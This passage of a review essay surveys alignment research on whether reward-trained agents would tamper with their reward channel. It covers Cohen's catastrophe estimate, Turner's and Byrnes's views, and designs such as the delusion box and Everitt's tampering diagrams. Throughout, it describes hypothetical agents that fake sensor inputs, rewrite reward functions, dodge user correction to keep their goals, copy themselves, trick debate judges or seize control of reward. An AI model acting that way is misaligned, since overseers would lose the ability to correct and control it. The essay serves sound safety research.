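Designers could instead give two agents opposite goals. Cohen compares this to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, while everyone hopes the balls will collide above it every time. If the agents act by advising people, an agent that loses people's trust can no longer restrain the other. His essay applies this to *AI debate*, in which two agents argue about a question and a judge decides which one gets the reward. Either agent could gain by tricking the judge into running harmful code. Even if each debate had an independent 80% chance of being safe, the chance that eight in a row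 were safe would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

On Cohen's account, the most advanced agent can always use more energy to protect its own channel, so once it has won, it has no obvious reason to honour its offer and spend any on the guards. A guard that earns reward by reporting misconduct might therefore do better to report the plan. Perhaps the guards could inspect the agent's program and confirm that it would keep the promise, but then the outcome depends on what they can verify. The argument also doesn't apply to guards that don't maximise long-term reward, such as programs that imitate people, because assumptions 1 to 4 don't imply that those programs would try to control a reward channel.

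### How Cohen arrives at 39%

Cohen wrote his later essay for a prize that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered for work on AI risk. He takes the question to be how likely AI is ever to cause an existential catastrophe, by which he means the death of everyone, given that someone deploys artificial general intelligence by 2070.

He starts by listing the ways people might survive. He then gives each one a credence (a degree of belief), deliberately set too high, and adds the credences up.

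| Way out | Credence |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous kinds of advanced AI and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A group acting without such laws stops everyone else, using conventional weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| A group acting without such laws stops everyone else, using a very advanced AI that escapes one of the six assumptions | 13% |
| Fewer than ten groups ever run such agents carelessly, even where the law allows it | 3% |
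| At least one assumption fails for every such agent that careless groups run | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and less if they can happen together. So if the list is complete and none of the credences is too low, the chance of survival is at most 61% and the chance of catastrophe is at least 39%.

The 20% figure for governments comes from thirteen conditions, most about particular countries passing a law. For example, Cohen gives 60% for the United States, 75% for China, 90% for the European Union and 50% for Saudi Arabia. If the thirteen were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 0.1%. He instead assumes that countries would largely act together, puts the chance of laws passing in every place that matters at 30%, and lowers this to 20% because governments also have to enforce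 the laws.

The last way out requires every agent to violate at least one of the six assumptions, because a single agent that meets them all could be enough for a catastrophe. Cohen allows a 15% chance that assumption 5 fails for at least a tenth of the agents in question, a 10% chance that assumption 1 fails for at least a twentieth, and a 5% chance that assumption 6 fails for at least a hundredth. He allows a 10% chance that every agent violates at least one assumption.

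The chance that people stop dangerous AI makes up 48 of the 61 points, and the chance that the assumptions fail makes up only 10. The calculation is therefore of little use to anyone who seriously doubts the assumptions. If someone put the chance that they fail at 49% instead of 10%, the total would be 100%, and the method would no longer give a minimum risk above zero. The estimate for the fourth way out reflects Cohen's low opinion of most existing safety proposals. He invites readers who disagree to raise it to 5%, which lowers the minimum risk only to 37%.

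### Objections from readers

One reader thought two of the credences nearly contradicted each other. Cohen gives 90% to a European ban, but only 50% to the condition that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber either can't find a place he wants to live that permits the work or retires before he can do it. The reader took this to mean that Schmidhuber had a good chance of building dangerous AI within about 20 years, so Europe would have to act very fast. Cohen answered that the condition concerns what the law allows Schmidhuber to do, not whether he would succeed. He added that his real credence in a European ban was far below 90%.

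Other readers disliked Cohen's appeal to peer review. He had written that professional computer scientists had certified the 2022 paper's argument as valid. His critics replied that reviewers miss many mistakes and that journals rarely retract papers. Cohen maintained that reviewers do try to check validity, and offered to bet on a survey of academics. When another reader pointed out that the essay's title seemed to extend the reviewers' approval to his probability estimates, he changed it. He made those estimates after the paper was reviewed, and they rest on his judgement alone.

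One reader could follow the argument as far as an agent intervening in its reward, but could not see how a catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. This is the complaint that affects the 39% most directly, and Cohen did not answer it, though he answered the reader's other points. Elsewhere in the essay, he supplies some of what is missing by defining dangerous AI as AI that plans over the long term with a learned model of the real world. He also notes that the agent must be able to run the experiment, and treats an impossible experiment as an infinitely expensive one, so that assumption 4 covers the case.

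The argument also depends on other premises outside the list. Further resources must keep making the channel safer, by enough to outweigh the danger of acquiring them. The agent must take the resources that people live on, and taking them must be safer for the agent than leaving people enough to survive. These premises are plausible for the agent that Cohen describes, but his sum omits the possibility that all six assumptions hold and people survive anyway. If someone accepted all his credences and gave the missing premises an 80% chance of holding when all six assumptions hold, the minimum risk would fall from 39% to about 31%. Cohen's total also omits other ways in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and he says that anyone who believes in those may need to add them.

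## The case that trained agents do not aim at reward

Cohen's argument is about an agent that chooses its actions to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that training usually produces such an agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes a program while it learns, and that the finished program need not aim at reward or even contain a hypothesis about it.

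Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. If the robot is a reward optimizer and gets a chance to press the button itself, it will do so and leave the trash on the floor. Turner expects the robot to keep putting trash in the can instead.

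### What reward does during training

Many programs learn by a method called *policy gradient*. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and it gives each action a in a situation s a probability πθ(a | s). After an action, the simplest version of the method changes the parameters by

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

*R* is the reward that followed, *α* is a small number that sets the step size, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. A large reward makes the program more likely to repeat what it did. The reward enters the calculation that changes the policy, but the policy need not receive the reward as an input or predict it.

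Turner illustrates this with someone who eats pizza with friends. Several thoughts led to the first bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes those thoughts more likely to guide the person next time. If the person was also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought gets stronger too. Turner accepts that someone could come to care about reward in this way, but he sees no reason to expect it in general. Similarly, if the robot works in a blue room, it could in principle put trash away in order to see a blue wall, but nobody worries that it will become obsessed with blue walls.

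Turner originally claimed in the essay that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction doesn't affect his main point, since the formula still doesn't require the policy to represent reward.

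Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates the point by comparing reinforcement learning to breeding dogs. Someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the others. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none of them has ever had a biscuit. Ringer thinks this is closer than the common comparison to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits, because training selects policies without offering them anything.

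Ringer applies this to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent got its reward for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Ringer finds this unsurprising, because the rewards had selected for "always move right" just as much as for "move towards the coin".

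Ringer goes further and says that a learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. This doesn't follow, because a program can know about things it has never observed, and designers can also give it the reward as an input, as in Cohen's argument. Ringer is describing a program without that input, so one question for both sides is which kind developers will build.

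### Selection for whatever goes with reward

Turner argues that training selects as strongly for aiming at anything that goes along with reward as for aiming at reward itself. He is answering the natural objection that training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, so it should eventually produce policies that aim at reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects.

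This is the same tie as the one between distal and proximal models, but between policies. Because of it, we can't conclude either that the agent will seek reward or that it won't, so Turner needs a further reason to expect one outcome over the other.

He also points to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. Cohen answers on Hear This Idea that evolution is slow and is still acting on us. If people survive for many more generations, he expects more of them to aim explicitly at passing on their genes. Evolution also works only through changes in real people, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted human behaviour to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks and adjust the policy in advance.

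Cohen's answer is a reason to expect better algorithms to come closer to producing reward maximisers. But Cohen also concedes much of Turner's point by accepting that a policy may not become a reward maximiser if selection is poor and the updates are far apart. The example of evolution therefore can't settle what a particular training method will produce.

### An agent that never tried tampering

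Turner also argues from the limits of exploration. Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward eventually, but the proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world. If they applied to people, Turner remarks, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so practical agents don't explore that way. If a robot has never pressed its own reward button, it has never received a reward for pressing it, so the policy-gradient formula has not made pressing more likely.

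This gives less protection the longer training lasts. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in each training session. The chance that it presses at least once is about 10% over 100,000 sessions and above 99.99% over ten million. A single press might not change the policy much, but each one makes the next more likely.

Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee what pressing it would do. By then, the robot already cares about putting trash away. It can predict that pressing the button would reinforce pressing it and lead its future self to neglect the trash, so it decides not to press.

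A reader of Cohen's essay makes the same point with the example of a monk. The monk can predict that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation he has experienced, which is the hypothesis that Cohen's first assumption requires him to form. He also knows that taking them would redirect his goals towards the drug and away from things like seeing other people smile. He may decline for that reason, in which case his prediction is part of why he stays away.

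Cohen's remarks about imagined sperm banks suggest an answer to the argument from exploration. If an algorithm can train a policy on imagined situations, it can reinforce tampering that the agent has never tried. But the rewards in those situations are only predictions. If nobody has ever disturbed the reward channel, the distal and proximal models still fit the observations equally well, so whether the agent learns to tamper from imagined situations depends on its prior.

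### Why the order of learning matters

If the robot has to care about trash before it understands the button, the order in which it learns things matters. In 2022, Turner thought an AI would start to form motivations about reward only after it had formed others. People seem to develop in this order. They value their friends and interests long before they hear that the brain has a reward system, and they often keep those values afterward.

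Turner no longer makes this argument about language models. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he explains that they learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. It may also have read that clever AIs always pursue reward, and then act as it expects a clever AI would. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously.

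The variety of training tasks might also lead agents to aim at reward. An agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets uses different skills for each, but "do what gets reward" works for both. Turner noted in 2022 that training might strengthen this motive across many tasks, but each specific skill only in its own context. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that a single goal that applies in every context might prevail because it is simple or because it is reinforced more often. Turner replies that training selects equally hard for doing the rewarded activities themselves. That is true within each task, but it doesn't show that a collection of separate motives is as easy to learn as one general motive.

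Turner discussed the order of learning with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski agreed that trying to control reward isn't part of the definition of an agent. But he worried that no feedback could discourage agents from doing so, because an accurate model of the process that delivers rewards will always predict them at least as well as any equally competent rival model. Turner answered that the timing of rewards might still help. If an agent first learns to value making diamonds and discovers its training process later, its diamond-seeking part may already be earning all the reward, so training would do little to strengthen a newer, reward-seeking part.

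Demski doubted, with low confidence, that timing matters this much. He suspected that a large neural network behaves as if all its hypotheses were present from the start, so that evidence has much the same effect whenever it arrives. He thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner replied with the example of an AI that cares about diamonds, finds out about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero, so that later rewards cannot change its values. This shows that order can matter, but only for an agent that can interfere with its own training. Pope accepts that an agent with such values would probably want control of the reward button, to stop anyone from changing those values.

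Turner also objected that reinforcement learning doesn't train an agent to predict its rewards. Whether this answers Demski depends on the program. If part of the agent predicts reward, training corrects that part's mistakes, and an accurate model of the channel has the advantage that Demski describes. In a program that learns only by policy gradient, training compares actions by the reward that follows them. A reward-seeking policy will earn at least as much as an equally capable trash-collecting one, but the two earn the same as long as neither tampers. Demski's argument is therefore a reason to think that feedback won't remove a reward-seeking motive once the agent has one, but it doesn't show that the motive will arise.

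### Learning a new game from its score

Cohen claims that an agent will probably consider the distal model, and he thinks his critics misread this as a claim that it will consider nothing else. In his main reply, he returns to the agent that has to work out what earns reward in one unfamiliar video game after another. One critic answered that the agent could do this as people do, by starting with an idea of what success in a game looks like and adjusting it during play. Cohen replied that adjusting an idea of success to fit the rewards, and then pursuing success, is the same as deliberately optimising reward. He expects an agent that finds this strategy works in new games to consider it elsewhere.

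A reader of Cohen's essay suggested that the agent might pursue a high score because it likes games or is competitive, without caring about reward for its own sake. Cohen thinks the deeper motive doesn't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we wouldn't need to know why he wanted to go in to predict that he would end up in jail.

But the motive matters when there is another way to get the reward. Someone who enters the White House to see a painting will stay outside if the painting is on loan to a museum. Similarly, an agent that plays because it likes games may have no interest in a fake score, even if it has studied the score to learn the rules. The video-game example supports Cohen's assumption that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about reward, but it is weaker evidence that the agent will choose reward over the game.

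Cohen has a stronger version of the reply that doesn't require the agent to care about reward itself. A chat assistant that has come to treat hearing "perfect, that's great" from its user as its whole goal might interfere with what its microphone picks up, and an agent playing a Mario game might tamper with its view of the score. Cohen argues that any agent that has to keep learning what its goal is must get that information through some physical channel, and it can consider the hypothesis that controlling the channel is enough to achieve its goal.

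This partly answers Turner's argument, because an agent can care about something that merely accompanied reward and still have a reason to tamper. If the agent came to value a signal, such as a score or a phrase, Cohen's problem applies to that signal instead of the reward. The trash robot is different if training has left it with a fixed concern for trash, since it no longer needs a signal to tell it what to pursue. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings. He considers the CoinRun agent insufficiently open-minded, because a rational agent in a new level would try one interpretation of its goal and revise it according to the reward. He adds that in some of these experiments the agent may not have been able to see any reward during the test, in which case it couldn't have revised its interpretation.

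### Wanting to win and believing that winning pays

Cohen also argues that some of the disagreement is only about language. He thinks that saying an agent "believes reward comes from winning at chess" means the same thing as saying it "just wants to win at chess". He prefers the first description because it shows that the outcome requires an enormous prior bias in favour of the distal model.

Both descriptions fit the agent's behaviour while it plays ordinary chess, but the monk shows that one can be true when the other is false. If wanting to live as a monk meant being certain that reward comes only from a monk's life, he would have to believe that narcotics give no pleasure. But he believes they would give a great deal, and he still doesn't want them.

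Suppose the robot assigns a 99% probability to receiving a reward of 1 if it presses the button. Under Cohen's translation, it is then nearly certain of a proximal model and should press the button. Under Turner's account, it can hold the same belief and leave the button alone, because it uses its world-model to work out how to get trash into the can. It doesn't need a bias against the proximal model, because believing that model doesn't change its goal.

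Cohen could reply that his argument doesn't cover an agent like this, because it isn't maximising reward. He would be right, but his argument would then apply only if training had produced a reward maximiser, which Turner disputes. If several goals would have earned the same reward in training, though, something other than reward must have determined that the robot came to care about trash. Turner's account therefore still relies on a bias in the learning process, but that bias affects which motives form, while Cohen's affects which predictions the agent believes.

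### Why people don't maximise dopamine

Both sides draw on human motivation. Most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their brain's reward system, and Turner thinks this is because they have learned to value other things. Cohen thinks it is because many human desires are innate. People feel attracted to others before they have had any sexual or romantic contact, so they can't have learned this desire from past rewards. He suggests that evolution may also have given us instincts that block shortcuts to pleasure. For example, when we are already full, chewing food and spitting it out seems disgusting and pointless. If some of our goals are innate, the fact that most people don't pursue this stimulation is weak evidence about a program that learns its goals from reward alone.

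Cohen accuses his critics of treating people as pure reinforcement learners, and notes that the words "innate" and "instinct" never appear in the post where they set out their theory of human values. A reader pointed out that he had misread the post. It says that the brain also learns by predicting what it will perceive, and it explicitly assumes a genetically hard-coded reward system. In this theory, evolution supplies circuits that produce reward in response to certain things, and people learn their values from those rewards.

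The correction removes Cohen's charge that his critics ignore instincts, but an innate reward circuit still differs from an innate desire. The circuit can teach someone to enjoy touch once it has happened, while the desire can make them seek it beforehand. Cohen's example of early attraction seems to require something closer to an innate desire. By contrast, *Two notions of a goal* holds that people learn most of their aims from feedback, with a few exceptions such as suckling. Both views could be right about different desires, so the human case may not clearly support either side.

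People also care more about reward than the argument suggests. Turner himself thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. A commenter on his later essay argued that many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably, and that they avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime.

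Cohen says the human case is the only point in Turner's essay that bears on whether an agent will consider the proximal model. He may be right about that, but Turner's arguments about exploration and the order of learning concern what the agent will want. Cohen would still need to answer them even if people had no learned values.

### A learned estimate that reward keeps correcting

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain learns, takes a position between Cohen's and Turner's. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he considers an agent that does make plans. It has a learned model of the world and a learned *value function*, which estimates how much reward to expect. The agent judges plans by this estimate because it can't get a score from the real reward function for a plan it hasn't carried out.

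Byrnes pictures the agent as a planner with desires, plus a demon that edits them. When an outcome brings more or less reward than the planner's desires implied, the demon adjusts the desires to reduce the mismatch. The demon doesn't understand the world and works by crude rules, such as crediting whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The whole system roughly maximises reward, but the planner inside it pursues whatever it currently desires.

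One standard way to make these corrections is *temporal-difference learning*, which slides by de Font Reaulx summarise as

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + δ

V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation, r is the reward that arrives, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation. The error δ is the agent's new estimate of total reward minus its previous estimate. Practical algorithms usually add only a fraction of δ to V(s) at each step.

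Suppose the trash robot chooses between cleaning, with an estimated value of 5, and pressing the button, with an estimated value of 0. Pressing would actually bring a reward of 10, and neither choice leads to any later reward. The robot cleans, receives 5 and has no error to correct. However often it cleans, its estimate for pressing stays at 0. If it presses the button once by accident, the error is 10 − 0 = 10, its estimate for pressing rises to 10, and it prefers the button from then on.

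Byrnes gives a human example in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), a reply to a proposal by reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains would register a high reward if they took it, but their value function assigns the plan a low value in advance. Some people with an addiction even take medicines that change how rewarding the substance is, which amounts to editing their own reward function to match their values.

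This supports Turner's claim that an agent can know about a source of reward and reject it. But Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because the same process would let an artificial agent protect a goal that its programmers never intended. Reward can correct a bad plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the agent has edited the reward function or copied itself to another computer.

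Byrnes leaves open whether the planner will desire reward. He distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent wants more reward if everything else is equal, from a strong one, in which it wants only reward. He expects weak drives to be more common because many things get credit at once. He also proposes a "finders keepers" rule. A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward, and later learns that certain brain signals predict it too. Candy already predicts the reward well, so no prediction error is left to make the child desire the signals. This gives a mechanism for Turner's argument about the order of learning, but it works only as long as the first desire keeps predicting the rewards correctly.

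In the discussion of his 2025 post, Byrnes considered an agent that gets reward when someone presses a button. A reader thought the agent's desires would change as it grew smarter. A simple agent would enjoy videos of someone pressing the button, a smarter one would care about the real button, and a still smarter one would notice the wire behind it. Byrnes replied that the videos would soon lose their appeal because no reward follows them. But he said an agent could understand how the wire works and still value a press of the real, connected button above everything else. Short-circuiting the wire would then destroy what it valued.

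An agent like that aims at a point partway along the reward channel, so it could still endanger the person who holds the button. Byrnes compares the arrangement to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and promising more in return for obedience. He thinks the agent could be very profitable until it became able to seize the button. Turner's argument may explain why an agent would leave its memory cell alone, but the agent might still have learned to want something that people must control to stay safe.

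### Which disagreements are about words

The phrase "the agent maximises reward" can refer to the learning algorithm or to the policy it produces. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between target states, which an agent acts to bring about, and success metrics, which measure how well it did. Turner doesn't dispute that reward is the success metric in training, but he denies that it must become the policy's target state. If training ends before people use the agent, only its target states guide what it does afterwards. In an agent that keeps learning, both kinds of goal operate together, so it matters in practice whether developers let their agents continue to learn.

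The argument also depends on the kind of algorithm. In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay addresses policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world, though he had earlier thought its main lessons applied more widely. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner agrees with Cohen that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would kill people and then keep its own reward high for ever, unless it had something like a constant reward. But he denies that training real programs brings them closer to AIXI.

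In discussions of language models, some researchers also use "wanting reward" to describe a model that does whatever would score well if nobody tampered with the scoring, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Turner calls this *specification gaming*, and his 2022 claim doesn't cover it. One commenter on his later essay saw little practical difference between such a model and one that wants the number itself. Another replied that developers who expected a model to want the number would put more effort into securing the reward function.

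Turner has described a result that would prove him wrong. A system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to maximise reward or shown examples of doing so, would have to choose reward over the finished task more than 70% of the time when it could have either but not both, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by rewriting the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

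## The case for separating the goal from the reward signal

Designers choose what an agent's algorithm adds up and maximises. If they choose something other than the number in the memory cell, the agent may gain nothing by holding a sheet of paper in front of the lens. Researchers began developing such designs about a decade before Cohen, Hutter and Osborne published their argument. In some, the designers write down the goal, and in others the agent has to learn it.

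### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave several ideal agents a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program d. The world produces an observation o, but the agent receives d(o) instead. A sheet of paper over the lens is a crude version of d, but a full delusion box could replace every image and every reward.

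The agents plan in the same way but differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward it receives | sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal that it recognises from its observations, the sooner the better | shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | the number of its correct predictions | produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
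| Knowledge-seeking | what it learns about its environment | no consistent use, because the box would hide what it wants to learn about |

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if it has one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), since a reward can't exceed 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

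P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.7, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 77%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward, yet it uses the box even more readily. Each step of delay halves the value of success to the agent. If real success takes ten steps and the box can imitate it in three, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰ = 1/128, or about 0.8%. Removing the reward is therefore not enough, and the goal must also depend on something other than what the agent observes.

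Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. They also consider an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent that wants only to keep its code intact. The box already supplies a perfect reward, so the agent only has to survive, much as Cohen's agent only has to guard its channel.

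### A goal defined on the agent's model of the world

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box, but few people want an agent that only collects knowledge. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) drew on human motivation for a remedy that would work with other goals. In his example, he believes his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them, and he cares whether they are happy. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

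His agent has a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to how good a situation is. Unlike a reward, this number doesn't arrive from outside. The agent infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world that the model describes. It uses the most probable model, which is the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) · ρ(q)

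where h is the history and ρ(q) is the prior weight of q. The model contains hidden states z that the agent can't observe directly, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Suppose the utility is the number on the magic box. The agent last saw 0.3 and has since covered the lens with a sheet that shows a 1. It thinks there is a 90% chance the box still shows 0.3 and a 10% chance the number has risen to 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35, and the 1 on the sheet isn't part of the sum. The agent may still cover the lens to find out how the camera works, but it has no reason to leave the sheet there.

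*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the proposal, notes that such a utility function must depend on the agent's entire history because the model depends on it. The latest image would show a 1, but only the earlier steps show that the agent put it there.

The designers must define this utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard says how they can do this depends on what they know about the environment. In chess, they know the environment completely and can write the model themselves. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a utility function of this kind. They have partial knowledge of the physical world, so they supply specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent looks for structures in its model that match. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard says the approach won't work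 in arbitrary environments. He supports the approach with two worked examples but gives no general proof.

A specification could also match the wrong structure. Photographs of the magic box resemble both the box and the camera's image of it. The matching rule and the way the model divides up the world determine which of the two the agent cares about. If nobody has ever disturbed the camera, a model that contains only images may predict as well as one that contains a box, and the prior ρ then determines which model the agent uses. The ambiguity between distal and proximal now concerns what the specification means rather than where the reward comes from. If the specification is matched correctly, though, putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera doesn't change the agent's goal.

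In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answers the worry that the agent's model may be inaccurate. He says that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a good answer for errors that lead to bad predictions. But confusing the box with its image causes no bad predictions as long as the camera works, so the agent could be highly competent and still have the wrong goal.

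### Reward as evidence about an unknown goal

Some goals are too vague to specify in advance, so *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) has the agent learn its utility function from reward. A person or program, called the *principal*, observes the state of the world s and gives an inner reward equal to that state's true utility. Any distortion in the state can change this reward before the agent receives it. For example, if a sheet with a 1 on it covers the lens, the agent receives a 1 whatever the inner reward was.

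The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will *receive* reward r in state s, including the effects of tampering. C(u) is the weight it gives to each possible utility function u. These weights imply a second prediction, C(r | s), the total weight of the utility functions that assign the value r to state s.

Suppose the agent can clean a room or cover the lens with a 1. It gives weight 0.8 to a utility function in which a clean room is worth 1 and a covered lens is worth 0, and weight 0.2 to one with those values swapped.

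| Action | Probability of receiving a 1 (B) | Probability that the result is worth 1 (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the lens | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent that takes each reward as evidence of what is good, with no account of how a reward can be wrong, will cover the lens. It foresees that it will receive a 1 and then believe that covered lenses are good, so it values covering the lens at 1 and cleaning at 0.8. It cannot discount the reward as a doctor who knows about the lamp discounts the thermometer reading. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does, because after a reward of r it rules out every utility function that does not assign r to the present state.

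Their remedy is a restriction on actions. The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. Cleaning passes, since both probabilities are 0.8. Covering the lens fails, since one is 1 and the other 0.2. For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The received reward has dropped out, so the agent judges each action by what it currently believes about the goal. It still learns from the rewards that follow. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would be tampering.

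The restriction is attractive because designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensor inside the agent's model. But they do have to supply the prior C(u), and the protection depends on it. Suppose C put all its weight on a utility function that assigns 1 to an image of a 1, whatever causes the image. B and C would then both predict a reward of 1 for covering the lens, and the restriction would allow it. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify a prior that agrees with B in every undistorted state.

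The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately distorts them. If the camera broke and produced a 1 by accident, the agent would treat it as accurate and revise its goal.

### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

The tampering so far has been at the sensor, but an agent might also alter the program that turns sensory data into a reward. Everitt and colleagues call this *reward function tampering*, and include interference with the feedback that people use to update the program. They call interference with the data *input tampering*, as when a self-driving car exploits a satellite-navigation bug to appear to have arrived. In the box example, rewriting the character-recognition software is reward function tampering, and covering the lens is input tampering.

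They analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. Three such paths matter here:

action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

action → sensor → observation → reward

Designers want the agent to use the top path. The middle path represents reward function tampering, and the bottom one represents input tampering. A path makes an incentive possible but not certain, and without the path there can be no incentive. The aim is therefore to design agents whose diagrams lack the two unwanted paths.

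The running example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants each diamond to count +1 and each rock −1. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for diamonds and rocks between +1 and −1. Suppose one diamond and two rocks are within reach. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1, pushes in all three objects and receives 3, although the user would score this as 1 − 2 = −1.

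*Current-reward-function optimisation* removes the agent's gain from changing its reward function. When the agent imagines a future, it scores that future with the reward function it has now, not the one it would have by then. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to a design that Schmidhuber published in 2007. If Θ stands for the settings of the reward function, the agent maximises Σ R(s; Θ_now) rather than Σ R(s; Θ_later). Changing the numbers on the tiles doesn't change Θ_now, so it doesn't raise the score of any plan.

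The agent's later choices will still follow whatever reward function it has then. If it takes this into account, it has a reason to keep its present function. In the grid, it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though its present function would govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles, and it collects diamonds after the correction. Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate.

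Cohen considers reward function tampering an imaginary problem for agents that plan with a model. The designers give such an agent its reward function, so it doesn't have to model the function as something its actions could change. He thinks the danger lies in the function's inputs, because an agent that optimises a fixed function of its observations would create other agents to gain power and supply it with the highest-scoring observations.

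### Rewarding beliefs in place of observations

Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a separate problem with its own remedies. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. An ordinary agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

If some fixed sequence of actions completes the task, one remedy is to reward the agent only for following that sequence exactly. This remedy is mainly theoretical, because designers who could write such a reward function could more easily program the actions themselves.

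The more useful remedy builds on Hibbard's proposal. The reward function takes the agent's *belief state* as input, which is the summary of past actions and observations it uses to predict what comes next. An agent that remembers taping a picture of a diamond to its lens doesn't believe that a diamond is there. In the diagram, observations now affect reward only through the agent's beliefs.

The reward function has to read these beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one format would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the other. An agent that plans for this may try to keep its predictive model from changing, just as the agent in the first grid tried to keep its reward function.

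The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model learn to predict observations only if some future observation could reveal them. In the grid, the agent can clear its lens, and it has to remember where the real diamonds are to predict what it will then see.

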